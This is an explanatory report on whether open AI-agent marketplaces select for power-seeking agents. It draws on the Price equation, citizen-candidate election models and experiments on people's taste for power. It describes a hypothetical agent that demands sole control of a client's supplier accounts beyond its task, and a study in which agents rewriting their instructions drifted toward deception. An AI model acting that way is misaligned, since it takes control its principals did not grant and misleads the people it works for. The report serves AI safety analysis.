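# Do open competitive environments select for power-seeking AI agents?

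## What does it mean to select for power-seeking?

AI agents have begun to compete with one another for paid work. An AI agent is a model together with the instructions, tools and memory it uses to act. Its deployer is the person or firm that runs it and can change, copy or stop it. On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for AI agents. Deployers list their agents there and set prices, and each agent builds a reputation from job to job under one lasting identity, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Castro (2026) reports in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* that users and agents can also post jobs for other agents to bid on.

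Suppose that five agents on a market of this kind bid for a job buying a small firm's supplies for a month. Four offer to do the buying and report back. The fifth also asks for sole control of the firm's supplier accounts, which the job does not require. The firm hires it anyway because its bid looks the most thorough. Its deployer, pleased with the income, enters ten more copies, and the deployers of the losing agents drop them or rewrite them to resemble the winner. After enough rounds, most agents on the market may ask for control of accounts, although nobody intended this. But the request might instead alarm the firm into hiring one of the other four, and deployers would then copy that agent. Whether open competition tends to multiply agents like the fifth is a question about selection, and answering it requires some definitions and one equation.

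### Power and power-seeking

Power here means the ability to determine outcomes for others or to control resources they depend on. The part about outcomes comes from *Preferences for Power*, by the economists Pikulina and Tergiman (2017). The part about resources comes from a social psychology definition, "asymmetric control over valued resources", which they quote in slides for a conference talk on the same work (2020). The fifth bidder fits both parts because, with sole control of the accounts, it decides when suppliers are paid, and the firm cannot buy anything without it.

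Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task needs. An agent that buys supplies needs some authority to spend, so using that authority is not power-seeking, but asking for sole control is. The distinction can be hard to apply when a loosely worded task leaves open how much control it needs. Some philosophers use a much broader definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts pursuing self-preservation, resources, information and cognitive enhancement as power-seeking, because all of them raise an agent's ability to reach its goals. By that definition, an agent that looks up a price list has gained a little power. The narrower definition excludes such cases, which matters when counting the power-seekers in a population of agents.

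People and agents can seek power as a means to some other goal (instrumental power-seeking) or for its own sake (an intrinsic preference for power), a distinction Bertrand Russell drew in 1938. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) measures the intrinsic preference in people. Each participant first chose between ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the experimenters found two divisions that the participant valued equally. Participants then said how much they would pay to choose between those two divisions themselves instead of leaving the choice to someone else. A person who cares only about results has no reason to pay anything. The choice was private and did not affect the participant's own earnings, which rules out status and gain as motives. Of the 1,514 people for whom the experimenters found such a pair, 41.4% were willing to pay to choose, while 18.8% would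 have paid to avoid choosing.

The motive for seeking power matters less for selection among AI agents than it does in this experiment, because a deployer who copies a profitable agent copies whatever made it act as it did. The motive makes a difference when conditions change. An agent that seeks control only because it helps with the job should stop once it no longer helps, while an agent with an intrinsic preference for control should keep seeking it even at a loss. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns the instrumental kind and starts from the claim that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this claim does not imply that agents will pursue power.

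### What makes an environment open

An open competitive environment is one where almost anyone can enter agents, agents compete for limited resources, and there is little oversight. Real markets have these features to different degrees. OKX tested its marketplace with 50 early providers before opening it to developers, and Castro reports that a security firm will check wallets and tokens before agents can transact. A market with those checks is less open than a forum where anybody can post an agent without review.

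In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also sort agent markets by whether they are planned or emerge without a plan, and by their permeability, meaning how freely they mix with the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to a large, unplanned and highly permeable economy, where agents transact faster and in greater numbers than people can directly oversee. Permeability makes the question of selection for power-seeking more important, because an agent that gains control in a permeable market controls things people use. But it doesn't determine whether seeking control helps an agent win.

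### Entry, contest and change in office

Suppose 10% of the agents that deployers could put on a market are power-seekers, but 40% of the agents holding the market's largest contracts are. That gap could have arisen in three different ways.

Perhaps 40% of the bidders were already power-seekers before anyone chose among them. That would be entry selection, the skew that arises from who chooses to compete or is entered by someone else. To show it, a researcher has to compare those who enter with those who could have entered but didn't, before any contest begins. Among people, that means giving would-be candidates and everyone else a test like Gomez-Martinez and Herz's. Citizen-candidate models, in which any citizen can run for office at a cost, provide the theory for this step. Deployers usually decide whether an AI agent enters, so for AI agents the researcher has to compare those that deployers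 list with those they keep off the market.

Or perhaps only 10% of the bidders were power-seekers, and they won far more than their share. Contest selection is the skew caused by who wins, survives or is copied. Comparing winners with losers is a start, but it is a poor test by itself, because a more capable model may win more contracts and also grab more control, even if grabbing control didn't help it win. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) shows how large that problem can be. Employees in six offices each sent an agent onto a trading floor to swap a book, and the researchers re-ran every floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model an agent ran on affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. A convincing test of contest selection would therefore enter pairs of agents that run on the same model and differ only in whether they seek power.

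It is also possible that 10% of the bidders and 10% of the winners were power-seekers on the day they won, and the rest became power-seekers afterwards. Holding power can change the holder. A politician may come to enjoy giving orders. An agent with a long contract fills its memory with records of decisions nobody questioned, and its deployer may loosen its instructions because it has done well. Testing this requires measuring the same holder before and after it gains power, preferably where chance decided who got the position, because winners might have changed differently from losers even without it.

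A survey of current office-holders cannot distinguish these three, however large it is, but the three need different remedies. Screening entrants for power-seeking does little if the trait appears only after a year in the job, and limiting how long an agent may hold a contract does little if nearly every bidder already seeks power.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a compact way to keep such effects separate. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes between two populations, usually parents and offspring. For agents in a market, the two populations can be the agents present in one round and those present in the next:

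ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is an agent's value of the trait. If z is 1 for a power-seeker and 0 for any other agent, then its average, Z, is the share of power-seekers, and ΔZ is the change in that share. The agent's reproductive success, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives, and W is the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E is an average over all the agents. According to the equation, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by average success, plus the average change in the trait from agent to copy, weighted by each agent's number of copies. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) measures success relative to the average, so W equals 1 and drops out.

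The covariance is positive when power-seekers leave more copies than other agents and negative when they leave fewer. If copies resemble their originals, whether a market selects for power-seeking depends largely on the sign of the covariance.

If 10% of agents in a population are power-seekers, and they have a 5% advantage in copying (1.05 copies per round against 1 for everyone else), the covariance between power-seeking and copying success is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. Dividing this by the average success, 1.005, gives the change in the power-seekers' share, which rises from 10% to about 10.45% in one round. Few observers would notice a change that small, but the ratio of power-seekers to others, which starts at 1 to 9, grows by a factor of 1.05 every round. After 50 rounds it is about 11.5 times its starting value, and power-seekers make up about 56% of the population. With a 5% disadvantage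 instead, their share would fall below 1% over the same 50 rounds.

| Rounds | Share with a 5% advantage | Share with a 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| 25 | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 56.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 93.6% | 0.07% |

These figures assume perfect copying and an advantage that stays at 5% however common power-seekers become, and either assumption could fail. Suppose deployers review the copies of power-seeking agents and remove the trait from one in twenty. Each power-seeker then leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 power-seeking copies, fewer than the one copy an ordinary agent leaves, so the share of power-seekers falls from the first round even though the covariance is still positive. Fairly light supervision of copying can therefore outweigh a modest competitive advantage. Transmission can also make a trait more common. In *Evolving Deception*,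 Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for a job from a client who judged them only by their public claims, and let the agents rewrite their own instructions after a session. The agents drifted towards deception, though no one copied winners or removed losers. In Price's equation, that drift falls entirely under the transmission term, as would any change in an agent caused by holding power.

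The equation can also describe entry. Gardner notes that the two populations it compares need not be generations, so the first can be all the agents deployers might enter and the second the agents they do enter. If w is 1 for agents that are entered and 0 for the rest, the covariance is between power-seeking and entry.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it does not predict anything, and some biologists have called it empty for that reason. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is the right answer for a child who is still learning what the game is about. The equation is useful here in a similarly modest way, because it identifies what an experiment has to measure. The size and sign of the covariance must come from evidence about particular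 markets.

### Competition does not fix the trait

Selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must vary in the trait, copies must resemble their originals, and some variants must leave more copies than others. If every agent seeks power to the same degree, competition cannot select for power-seeking, however fierce it is. If deployers write each new agent from scratch, a winner's traits are not passed on. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. They also point out that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, ban or copy, so an agent's success in a market partly reflects people's decisions. Researchers dispute how far AI systems outside the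 laboratory meet the three conditions.

Even where a population meets all three conditions, competition alone does not determine which trait spreads. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of twenty agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid one unit for each token (the small chunk of text in which models write), and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents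 were never told the payment rule or their results, so they could not have adapted to the rule on purpose.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populications in which the agents that left and the agents that were copied were chosen at random. This neutral condition removes systematic differences in success and leaves the effect of rewriting the instructions, which is roughly the transmission term. Accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that could not be distinguished from noise in ten runs but was large enough to justify the control. Without such a control, a rise in power-seeking in a population of agents may reflect a tendency of the model that rewrites the instructions.

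The market that charged for tokens did not directly reward accuracy, and accuracy collapsed. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so brevity and inaccuracy were correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changed the other. Philosophers of biology would say that there was selection *for* brevity but only selection *of* inaccuracy. The usual illustration is a toy that Sober discusses in *The Nature of Selection*. *From Toys to Games* describes it as holding balls of different sizes and colours on platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If those all happen to be green, the bottom fills with green balls because of their size, not their colour.

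Power-seeking could spread in two ways. Clients might hire agents because they take control, or they might hire agents that finish long jobs without asking for help, and such agents might also tend to gather more access than they need. The covariance between power-seeking and being hired is positive in both cases, and the share of power-seekers rises just as fast. But a rule that makes extra access worthless to the agent would remove the power-seekers' advantage only if the access won them the work.

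## What do economic models of candidacy say about who comes forward?

Economists have studied entry selection most closely in elections, where candidates give up money, time and privacy to run. The main theories of candidacy cover policy views, competence and honesty, but hardly touch on love of power. They are still relevant to it because, in all of them, potential candidates weigh what they would give up by running against all the rewards of holding office, including pay, bribes and the pleasure of having power over others.

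### The citizen-candidate model

In a citizen-candidate model, any citizen may run for office at a cost, and the winner carries out the policy he or she prefers. Older theories of elections usually assumed two parties that cared only about winning and would promise any policy to win. Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, and Besley and Coate (1997), in *An economic model of representative democracy*, developed the citizen-candidate approach independently.

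In the working-paper version, Besley and Coate (1995) divide an election into three stages: citizens decide whether to stand, everyone votes, and the winner chooses a policy. Once in office, the winner has no reason to choose any policy but the one she prefers, so voters ignore promises and judge candidates by what they would want to do. Each citizen can therefore predict how the election would go with or without her, and she stands if the difference is worth at least the cost of running. An equilibrium is a set of candidates in which no candidate would rather withdraw and no other citizen would rather join.

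A citizen may run for office to gain its rewards or to change policy. Osborne and Slivinski's model includes both motives. They place policies along a line, and each citizen loses one unit of satisfaction for every unit of distance between the winner's favourite policy and her own. The winner also receives rewards worth b, and running reduces every candidate's satisfaction by c.

Suppose the only candidate shares the views of the median citizen, with half the population on either side. A challenger with the same views would win half the time and would not change the policy, so he could expect b/2 − c from running, where b is the value of office and c is the cost of running. If b is 1.5 and c is 1, he would expect to lose 0.25, so he stays out. Osborne and Slivinski show that an unopposed candidacy is possible only if b is at most 2c, and they suggest the chair of an academic department as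 an office with such small rewards. For three or more candidates to tie for first place, b must be at least c times their number, because each candidate's small chance of winning has to be worth the cost. An office worth 6 can attract at most six tied candidates if running costs 1, and at most three if it costs 2.

In Osborne and Slivinski's model, people may run for office to influence policy even when holding office brings no rewards. If two candidates with opposing views would split the vote evenly, each is willing to run when their favourite policies are at least 2c apart, where c is the cost of running, because dropping out would turn an even chance of winning into certain defeat. The model also has equilibria in which a candidate with no chance of winning enters because she would take votes from the rival she likes least.

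In Osborne and Slivinski's model, the cost of running (c) and the rewards from office (b) largely determine how many people stand. They do less to determine what kind of people stand, because b and c are the same for everyone and citizens differ only in their views. A model can show whether people who love power are more likely to come forward only if it lets people differ in what they would gain from office, what they would give up for it, or how voters see them.

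### When able people have more to give up

Caselli and Morelli (2001), in *Bad Politicians*, let people differ in what they would give up. In their model, able citizens govern better and also earn more in private life. A citizen who stands wins with probability P and receives the rewards of office. Otherwise she returns to her ordinary income, and she pays the cost of campaigning either way. She therefore stands if

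P × (b − income) ≥ c.

Voters in the model prefer able politicians but see only an imperfect signal of ability. Suppose that office is worth 6, campaigning costs 1, and a candidate with a good signal wins half the time. Before campaign costs, an able citizen who earns 5 can expect to gain 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5 from running. This is less than the cost of campaigning, so she stays out. A less able citizen who earns 1 can expect to gain 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5, so he runs if his signal is good. Among citizens with good signals, the less able have the same chance of winning and give up less income by taking office, so if any able citizen runs, all of them do too.

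If the office is worth 7 instead of 6, the able citizen breaks even. Raising the rewards or lowering the cost of campaigning therefore improves the average quality of politicians, up to the point where everyone who seems able is already running. Caselli and Morelli stress that voters may know exactly who is able and still elect someone who isn't, because nobody better is on the ballot.

Their model of honesty works similarly. Everyone earns the same income, but dishonest politicians collect bribes on top of the ordinary rewards of office, so they have more to gain from holding it. Caselli and Morelli include power over other people among the ordinary rewards and assume that everyone values those rewards equally. If only some people enjoyed power, they would, like the dishonest, gain more from office while giving up the same income. They might even have an advantage over the dishonest, since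 voters in the model dislike being asked for bribes but may not mind, or notice, that a candidate enjoys giving orders.

The rewards from office also depend on who already holds it. Caselli and Morelli argue that politics brings less prestige and satisfaction when most politicians are incompetent, which discourages able people from joining. One country can then end up with mostly good politicians and another with mostly bad ones, even if their citizens are identical. Incumbents may make the difference last. In an example they construct, less able politicians who can pass for able vote to keep future rewards low so that stronger competitors stay out.

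### How the cost of running changes the result

The argument so far leaves out that good candidates are more likely to win. In *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, Dal Bó and Finan (2018) consider this advantage together with the cost of running and find that either can outweigh the other.

Their model has two parties. Each randomly draws a potential candidate, whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum v̄. Quality can be any trait that voters value, such as competence or integrity. Each potential candidate knows their own quality but not the other's when deciding whether to run. A lone candidate wins automatically. If both run, voters see the quality of each, and the better candidate wins if neither party has a built-in advantage. If neither runs, the parties draw again.

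In the first case, running costs everyone the same amount, set at 1. Better candidates are more confident of winning, so people run if their quality is above some cutoff. Someone exactly at the cutoff loses to any rival who runs, so she wins only if her rival's quality is below the cutoff, which has probability cutoff/v̄. She is indifferent about running when her expected reward, b × cutoff/v̄, equals the cost of 1, so the cutoff is v̄/b. Higher rewards lower the cutoff because they make running worthwhile for people with a smaller chance of winning, so the average candidate gets worse.

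Now suppose that the cost of running equals a person's quality, as it might if better people give up better jobs. Then only people whose quality is below a cutoff run. Someone at the cutoff beats every rival who runs, so she is certain to win. She is indifferent about running when her cost equals b, so the cutoff is b. In this case higher rewards improve the pool, because they attract people who had too much to give up before.

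The second result requires costs to rise "fast enough" with quality, which here means that v̄ must be greater than b. Below the cutoff, an extra unit of quality raises the chance of winning by 1/v̄, so it raises the expected reward by b/v̄. It also raises the cost by 1. If v̄ is greater than b, the cost rises faster than the expected reward, and people of higher quality have less reason to run.

With a maximum quality of 10, so that the average person eligible to run has a quality of 5, the two cases look like this:

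| Cost of running | Rewards b | Who runs | Average candidate | Average winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 2 | Quality above 5 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 1 for everyone | 5 | Quality above 2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Equal to quality | 2 | Quality below 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal to quality | 5 | Quality below 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The last column shows that the contest adds little. The average winner is never more than 0.9 above the average candidate, even though voters in this model see quality perfectly and always choose the better candidate. One reason is that many of the elections have only one candidate. Entry has a much larger effect. Average quality is 5 among eligible people, but 7.5 among candidates in the first row and 1 among those in the third.

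Dal Bó and Finan suggest that the cost of running for office may rise with competence but be the same for honest and dishonest people, since honesty does not obviously make running more costly. That would fit their reading of the evidence, in which higher salaries tend to attract better candidates and more opportunities for corruption tend to attract worse ones. A change in the rewards could thus make politicians both more competent and less honest.

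Like Osborne and Slivinski, they give everyone the same b, the value of holding office. Suppose instead that one person values office at 5 because she enjoys power, while everyone else values it at 2. If running costs 1 for everyone, half of her potential rivals stay out, so she wins at least half the time whatever her quality. Her expected benefit is therefore at least 2.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so she runs even if her quality is the lowest in the country.

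If the cost of running equals a person's quality, ordinary people run only if their quality is below 2, while people who love power run at any quality up to 5. Every candidate with a quality between 2 and 5 therefore loves power. Voters who care only about competence will elect such a candidate over any ordinary one, because the more able ordinary people have not run. Competence and love of power are then correlated among the candidates, even though they are unrelated in the population, so selecting for competence also selects for love of power.

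### What voters can see

Whether people with bad motives reach office also depends on whether voters can recognise them. Besley and Coate consider a society that elects one person to divide a fixed amount of wealth. A selfish winner keeps everything, and an altruist divides it equally. With 100 citizens and 100 units of wealth, a selfish citizen gets 1 unit under an altruist and nothing under another selfish ruler, so even selfish people vote for the altruist. A selfish challenger would get only his own vote. Another altruist has no reason to run, since the result would be the same. If the cost of running is low enough and the population contains at least two altruists, a single altruist stands unopposed in every equilibrium where citizens don't randomise their choices, even if nearly everyone is selfish.

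Even fully informed voters do not always elect the better candidate. In another of Besley and Coate's examples, two selfish people run for office, and one would govern more productively than the other. Each votes for himself or herself and a lottery breaks the tie, so the less productive candidate wins half the time. The more productive one could win by promising to share the extra wealth, but the promise would not be credible.

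The altruists in the first example win because voters know who they are. In Grosser and Palfrey's *Candidate Entry and Political Polarization*, citizens know their own policy views but not the candidates', and campaign promises carry no information because anyone can make them. Every candidate therefore has the same chance of winning. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same rule to decide whether to run, only people with relatively extreme views run.

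Extreme citizens run because they have more to lose from someone else's victory. Suppose policies range from −1 to 1, the winner is equally likely to be at either end, and each citizen's loss is the square of half the distance between the winner's policy and her own favourite. A citizen in the centre loses 0.25 whoever wins. A citizen at one end loses either nothing or 1, an average of 0.5, so she would gain twice as much as the centrist by setting policy herself. In the older model, a moderate could enter and win outright, but here he has no such advantage because voters can't tell that he is a moderate.

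Grosser and Palfrey find that higher costs of running leave fewer candidates with more extreme views, while higher rewards, which everyone values equally, bring more candidates with less extreme views. They also find that the pool becomes more extreme as the number of citizens grows, until, in the limit, only people at the very edges of the policy range run. Letting voters see whether a candidate is on the left or the right makes no difference, as long as views are spread symmetrically around the middle.

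### Honesty and public spirit

*Candidates, Character, and Corruption* (Bernheim and Kartik, 2010) applies a similar argument to character. People in the model differ in public spirit, which is how much they care about others, and in honesty, which determines how bad they would feel about taking money from a special interest. Voters cannot observe either trait before the election, so every candidate again has an equal chance of winning. Everyone also has the same alternative to politics, so differences in private careers do not affect who runs.

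The winner decides how much effort to put into a public good. A lobby then offers her money to approve a wasteful project funded by a fixed tax on every citizen. They make a deal if the project is worth more to the lobby than the smallest payment the winner would accept. That payment has to make up for her own share of the tax, her concern for everyone else who has to pay it, and her discomfort at being corrupt. If the tax is 1 per person, a completely dishonest and selfish winner who faces no legal penalty will accept any project worth more than 1 to the lobby. If she is equally dishonest but cares about the average citizen as much as herself, she will accept only projects worth more than 2.

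In Bernheim and Kartik's model, dishonest people always have at least as much to gain from office as honest people with the same public spirit, since they lose less by taking the lobby's money. Public spirit can raise or lower the gain from office, because people who care about others gain more from providing the public good, while selfish people gain more from selling out. The incentive to run is therefore U-shaped, with its highest point at one end or the other of the scale of public spirit. The keenest candidates are always dishonest, but they may be either the most selfish people, whom Bernheim and Kartik call Scoundrels, or the most public-spirited, whom they call Sell-Outs.

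As the cost of running falls towards zero, Scoundrels and Sell-Outs crowd out everybody else. The field grows until each candidate has only a tiny chance of winning. If someone of middling character still found it worthwhile to run, a Scoundrel or a Sell-Out outside the race would gain even more by running, and would join. Entry continues until only the people who gain most from running break even. All the candidates are then as dishonest as anyone in the population, although some would work hard for the public and others would not.

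Higher pay doesn't change the average quality of government in this situation. Sell-Outs are more eager to run when they expect bad government, because they care about its effects on others, while Scoundrels are relatively more eager when they expect good government. The mix of candidates adjusts until both types are equally eager to run. Pay is worth the same to both, so raising it only brings in more candidates. Stricter enforcement against corruption does raise average quality, because Scoundrels sell out more often and so lose more from it.

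When running is expensive and the number of candidates stays fixed, these effects can reverse. Bernheim and Kartik find that higher pay then raises the quality of the best possible outcome, while stricter enforcement tends to lower it or leave it unchanged. In the cases they find most interesting, stricter enforcement also makes the worst possible outcome worse, because a bad set of candidates can survive when fewer opportunists would challenge it.

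### Does cheap entry dilute power-seekers?

Low entry costs are part of what makes an environment open, so it matters whether they raise or lower the share of power-seekers among candidates. In Grosser and Palfrey's model, lower entry costs bring in more moderate people, whereas in Bernheim and Kartik's, only the keenest people run when entry costs are very low. An example invented for this report shows how both can be right.

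Suppose an office is worth 10 to ordinary citizens. Some people, called power-lovers here, also value power for its own sake, so the office is worth 18 to them. Voters cannot tell the two types apart, and each of N candidates has a 1/N chance of winning. People run if they expect to at least break even.

If running costs 3, ordinary citizens are willing to run in a field of up to three, since 10/3 is more than 3 and 10/4 is less. Power-lovers are willing to run in a field of up to six. With five power-lovers in the population, all five enter, and no ordinary citizen wants to be the sixth candidate. If the cost falls to 1, ordinary citizens are willing to run in a field of up to ten, so five of them join the five power-lovers.

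| Power-lovers in the population | Power-lovers among candidates, cost 3 | Power-lovers among candidates, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 10 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| 18 or more | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |

A low entry cost reduces power-lovers' share of the candidates only when there are few of them. At an entry cost of 1, ten power-lovers are enough to keep every ordinary citizen from running, and 18 or more fill the largest field that anyone would join. Even when a low cost does reduce their share, power-lovers remain overrepresented. In a population of 100, five power-lovers are 5% of the people but half of the candidates.

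Ordinary citizens enter only if there are fewer power-lovers than b/c, the ratio of ordinary rewards to the cost of running. This limit is 10/3 in the expensive race and 10 in the cheap one. Paying every winner 10 more would raise it as much as halving the cost. Once power-lovers are keen enough to enter first, how much they enjoy power makes little difference. If the extra pleasure were worth 80 instead of 8, every proportion in the table would be the same.

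Opening a contest to more people can undo the benefit of lowering the entry cost. If the cost stays at 1 and power-lovers remain 5% of the population, doubling the population to 200 produces ten power-lovers, and they become the only candidates. Population size also explains the apparent conflict between the two models. Grosser and Palfrey hold the number of citizens fixed when they lower the cost, so more moderate people enter. Bernheim and Kartik assume an unlimited supply of potential candidates, including enough of those keenest to run to fill the race, so ordinary people never enter when the cost is close to zero.

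### What the models assume

All of these models treat preferences as fixed, so nobody in them acquires a taste for power by holding office.

These models also assume that people decide for themselves whether to run, by weighing what they would gain and lose. Real parties recruit some candidates and discourage others, and an AI agent usually enters a market because its deployer lists it. When someone else decides who enters, eagerness gives a candidate no advantage unless the decision-maker benefits from it.

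Most of the models have a single office. Caselli and Morelli's model has many, but they all bring the same rewards and are filled in one election. If offices differed in power, people who love power might concentrate on the most powerful ones and leave the rest to others. Knowing what politicians are like on average would then tell us little about who holds the positions that matter most.

The models differ most in what they assume voters can see, and these assumptions affect the results most. Voters know everything relevant in Besley and Coate's model, see quality in Dal Bó and Finan's, get a noisy signal in Caselli and Morelli's, and know nothing about character in Bernheim and Kartik's. In the invented example, voters also can't see love of power. If they could see it and disliked it, a power-lover's lower chance of winning might offset her larger prize. But with a prize of 18 for her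 and 10 for an ordinary citizen, her chance would have to fall by about 44% before she was no keener to run than the ordinary citizen.

When Bernheim and Kartik let candidates in their model have different track records, they find that this information doesn't change the possible outcomes unless it is conclusive. Voters may punish a candidate with a suspicious past, but equally dishonest people with cleaner records can run instead.

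## Which people seek power, and do they get it?

Models of candidacy predict that people who enjoy power will be keener than others to run for office. Whether elections and promotions actually put them in power depends on how many such people there are, whether they come forward, and whether others choose them. Economists have studied how common the taste for power is through experiments in which people can give up money to control a stranger's pay. Researchers studying who runs and who wins have relied mostly on personality questionnaires, which measure love of power less directly.

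### Paying for control over strangers

Someone who pays to decide another person's income may enjoy deciding, or may want that person to be richer or poorer. Pikulina and Tergiman designed their Power Game to separate these motives. Two players start with $12.30 each. In the first part, one of them can pay up to $2 to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Suppose she pays $1 and sets her partner's earnings at $15. In the second part, she chooses between two fixed results. Either she gets $11.30 and her partner gets $15, or they each get $12.30. If she paid because she wanted her partner to have $15, she should choose the first result. If she chooses the second, she must have paid because she enjoys deciding.

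About 28% of participants had a taste for power and no concern for what their partner received. Including those who also cared about their partner's earnings, 36% had a taste for power. About another 47% kept their money. The 28% would give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings to choose how much their partner received, and the amounts they chose ranged from almost nothing to the maximum. By contrast, nearly all the participants who cared about their partner's earnings gave the maximum every time.

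The taste for power depended on direct control over a person. It almost disappeared when the partner was a charity, or when paying only meant that a computer set the partner's earnings at random. When Pikulina and Tergiman lowered the partner's maximum earnings to $12.30, so that a player who paid could not make her partner better off, about as many people paid, but they paid less.

In the Power Game, everyone has some influence over a partner, and the game sorts people into types without measuring how strongly they want power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz compare having power with having none, and measure in money how much people value it. The first step of their test was to find two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant valued equally. One division always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave the first stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that a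 program adjusted over ten rounds to find where the participant was indifferent between the two divisions.

That point also shows how much the participant cares about equality. Gomez-Martinez and Herz assume that people value a division at its total minus γ times the gap between the two strangers, where γ is the weight on equality. If x is the second stranger's amount at the point of indifference, then

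4,000 = (3,000 + x) − γ × (3,000 − x).

A person who cares only about the total is indifferent when x is 1,000, so γ is 0. The most common answer was 2,000, so γ is 1. Participants who gave this answer accepted inequality only if it left neither stranger worse off.

The second step involved two new strangers and measured how much the participant would pay to choose between the two divisions herself. She started with 2,000 points, and over ten rounds the price of choosing varied between a charge of 500 points and a bonus of 500.

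The 41.4% who paid to choose gave up 8.2% of their points on average, worth about 14 pence, and the 18.8% who paid to avoid choosing gave up 4.7%. The remaining 39.8% paid nothing either way. If the first step misjudged someone's point of indifference, she would have had a reason other than love of power to choose for herself, and the test would have overstated her love of power. But the average payment fell only slightly, from 49.9 to 43.9 points, among the 1,005 people whose first-step answers were perfectly consistent.

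People who paid more to choose put less weight on equality. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups, and viewed strong leaders and army rule more favourably. These links are modest, but they held when Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for age, income, education and personality. They suggest that if people who love power reached office more often, policy would move towards their views.

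People who seek power use it in very different ways. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players buy power over a partner's earnings, and the more they spent, the further they could move those earnings. Many bought more power than they used. Many also spent as much on control over worthless points as on control over money, so they seem to have valued the options themselves. Gidseg classed 28% of players as benevolent, because they never lowered a partner's earnings when they bought power, and 10% as malevolent, because they never raised them. The largest group, 37%, sometimes raised earnings and sometimes lowered them. The other 24% bought power once at most.

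Gidseg suggests that this last group, the least likely to seek power, might be the best to give it to. Those in the group who did buy power made the largest changes to their partners' earnings, and always increased them. This evidence is thin because it comes from one purchase each by about a third of the group, or roughly 8% of all players. Personality questionnaires did little to predict each player's type.

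### Love of power or dislike of being controlled?

People may also seek power to stop others from having it over them. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to measure this motive separately with a card game played by 244 students in Cologne. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card, and a higher bid gave her a better chance. In one round, the good card was worth 75 points to her and the bad one 25. If she won the right, she could take the 75. Otherwise her partner picked the card that suited him, which was equally likely to be good or bad for her, so she could expect 50 on average. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore bid the difference, 25.

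Players bid more than that, and more than their dislike of risk could explain. Neri and Rommeswinkel put the average excess at about a fifth of the amount at stake. In some rounds, the winner's choice of card also determined her partner's earnings, and in others her partner got the same amount whatever she picked. If players were paying for power, they should have bid more in the first kind of round, but bids in the two kinds did not differ detectably. Players also overbid by about as much in another version of the game, in which the winner had no choice to make and received the higher amount automatically, so she gained only protection from her partner's decision.

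Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of the bidders, depending on the version of the game, while love of power best explained fewer than 10%. The 56% includes people who may have wanted freedom of choice, because the original versions could not separate that motive from dislike of interference. The 77% comes from the version in which bidders could not win any power.

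This result conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to. A bidder in the card game never learned which card was good for her partner, so she could affect his earnings but could not decide them. Pikulina and Tergiman found that people stop valuing power when their influence is random, and Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that influencing someone without knowing the effect may not be very satisfying. Neri and Rommeswinkel's result establishes that the wish to avoid other people's control can also lead people to seek power, but it does not show that few people enjoy deliberate control over others. In most organisations, a person who turns down the top job has to work under whoever takes it. Good protection from the boss would remove that reason for wanting the job, but people who love power would still want it.

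### Who wants to run for office?

None of these experiments followed people into politics, but political scientists have compared the personalities of people who consider running for office with those of everyone else. Many use the "dark triad", a set of three traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse). Paulhus and Williams named the set in 2002, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors*. Others use honesty-humility, one of six dimensions in HEXACO, a standard model of personality. It combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score low on it tend to manipulate others, break rules and pursue status. Low honesty-humility overlaps heavily with what the three dark traits have in common.

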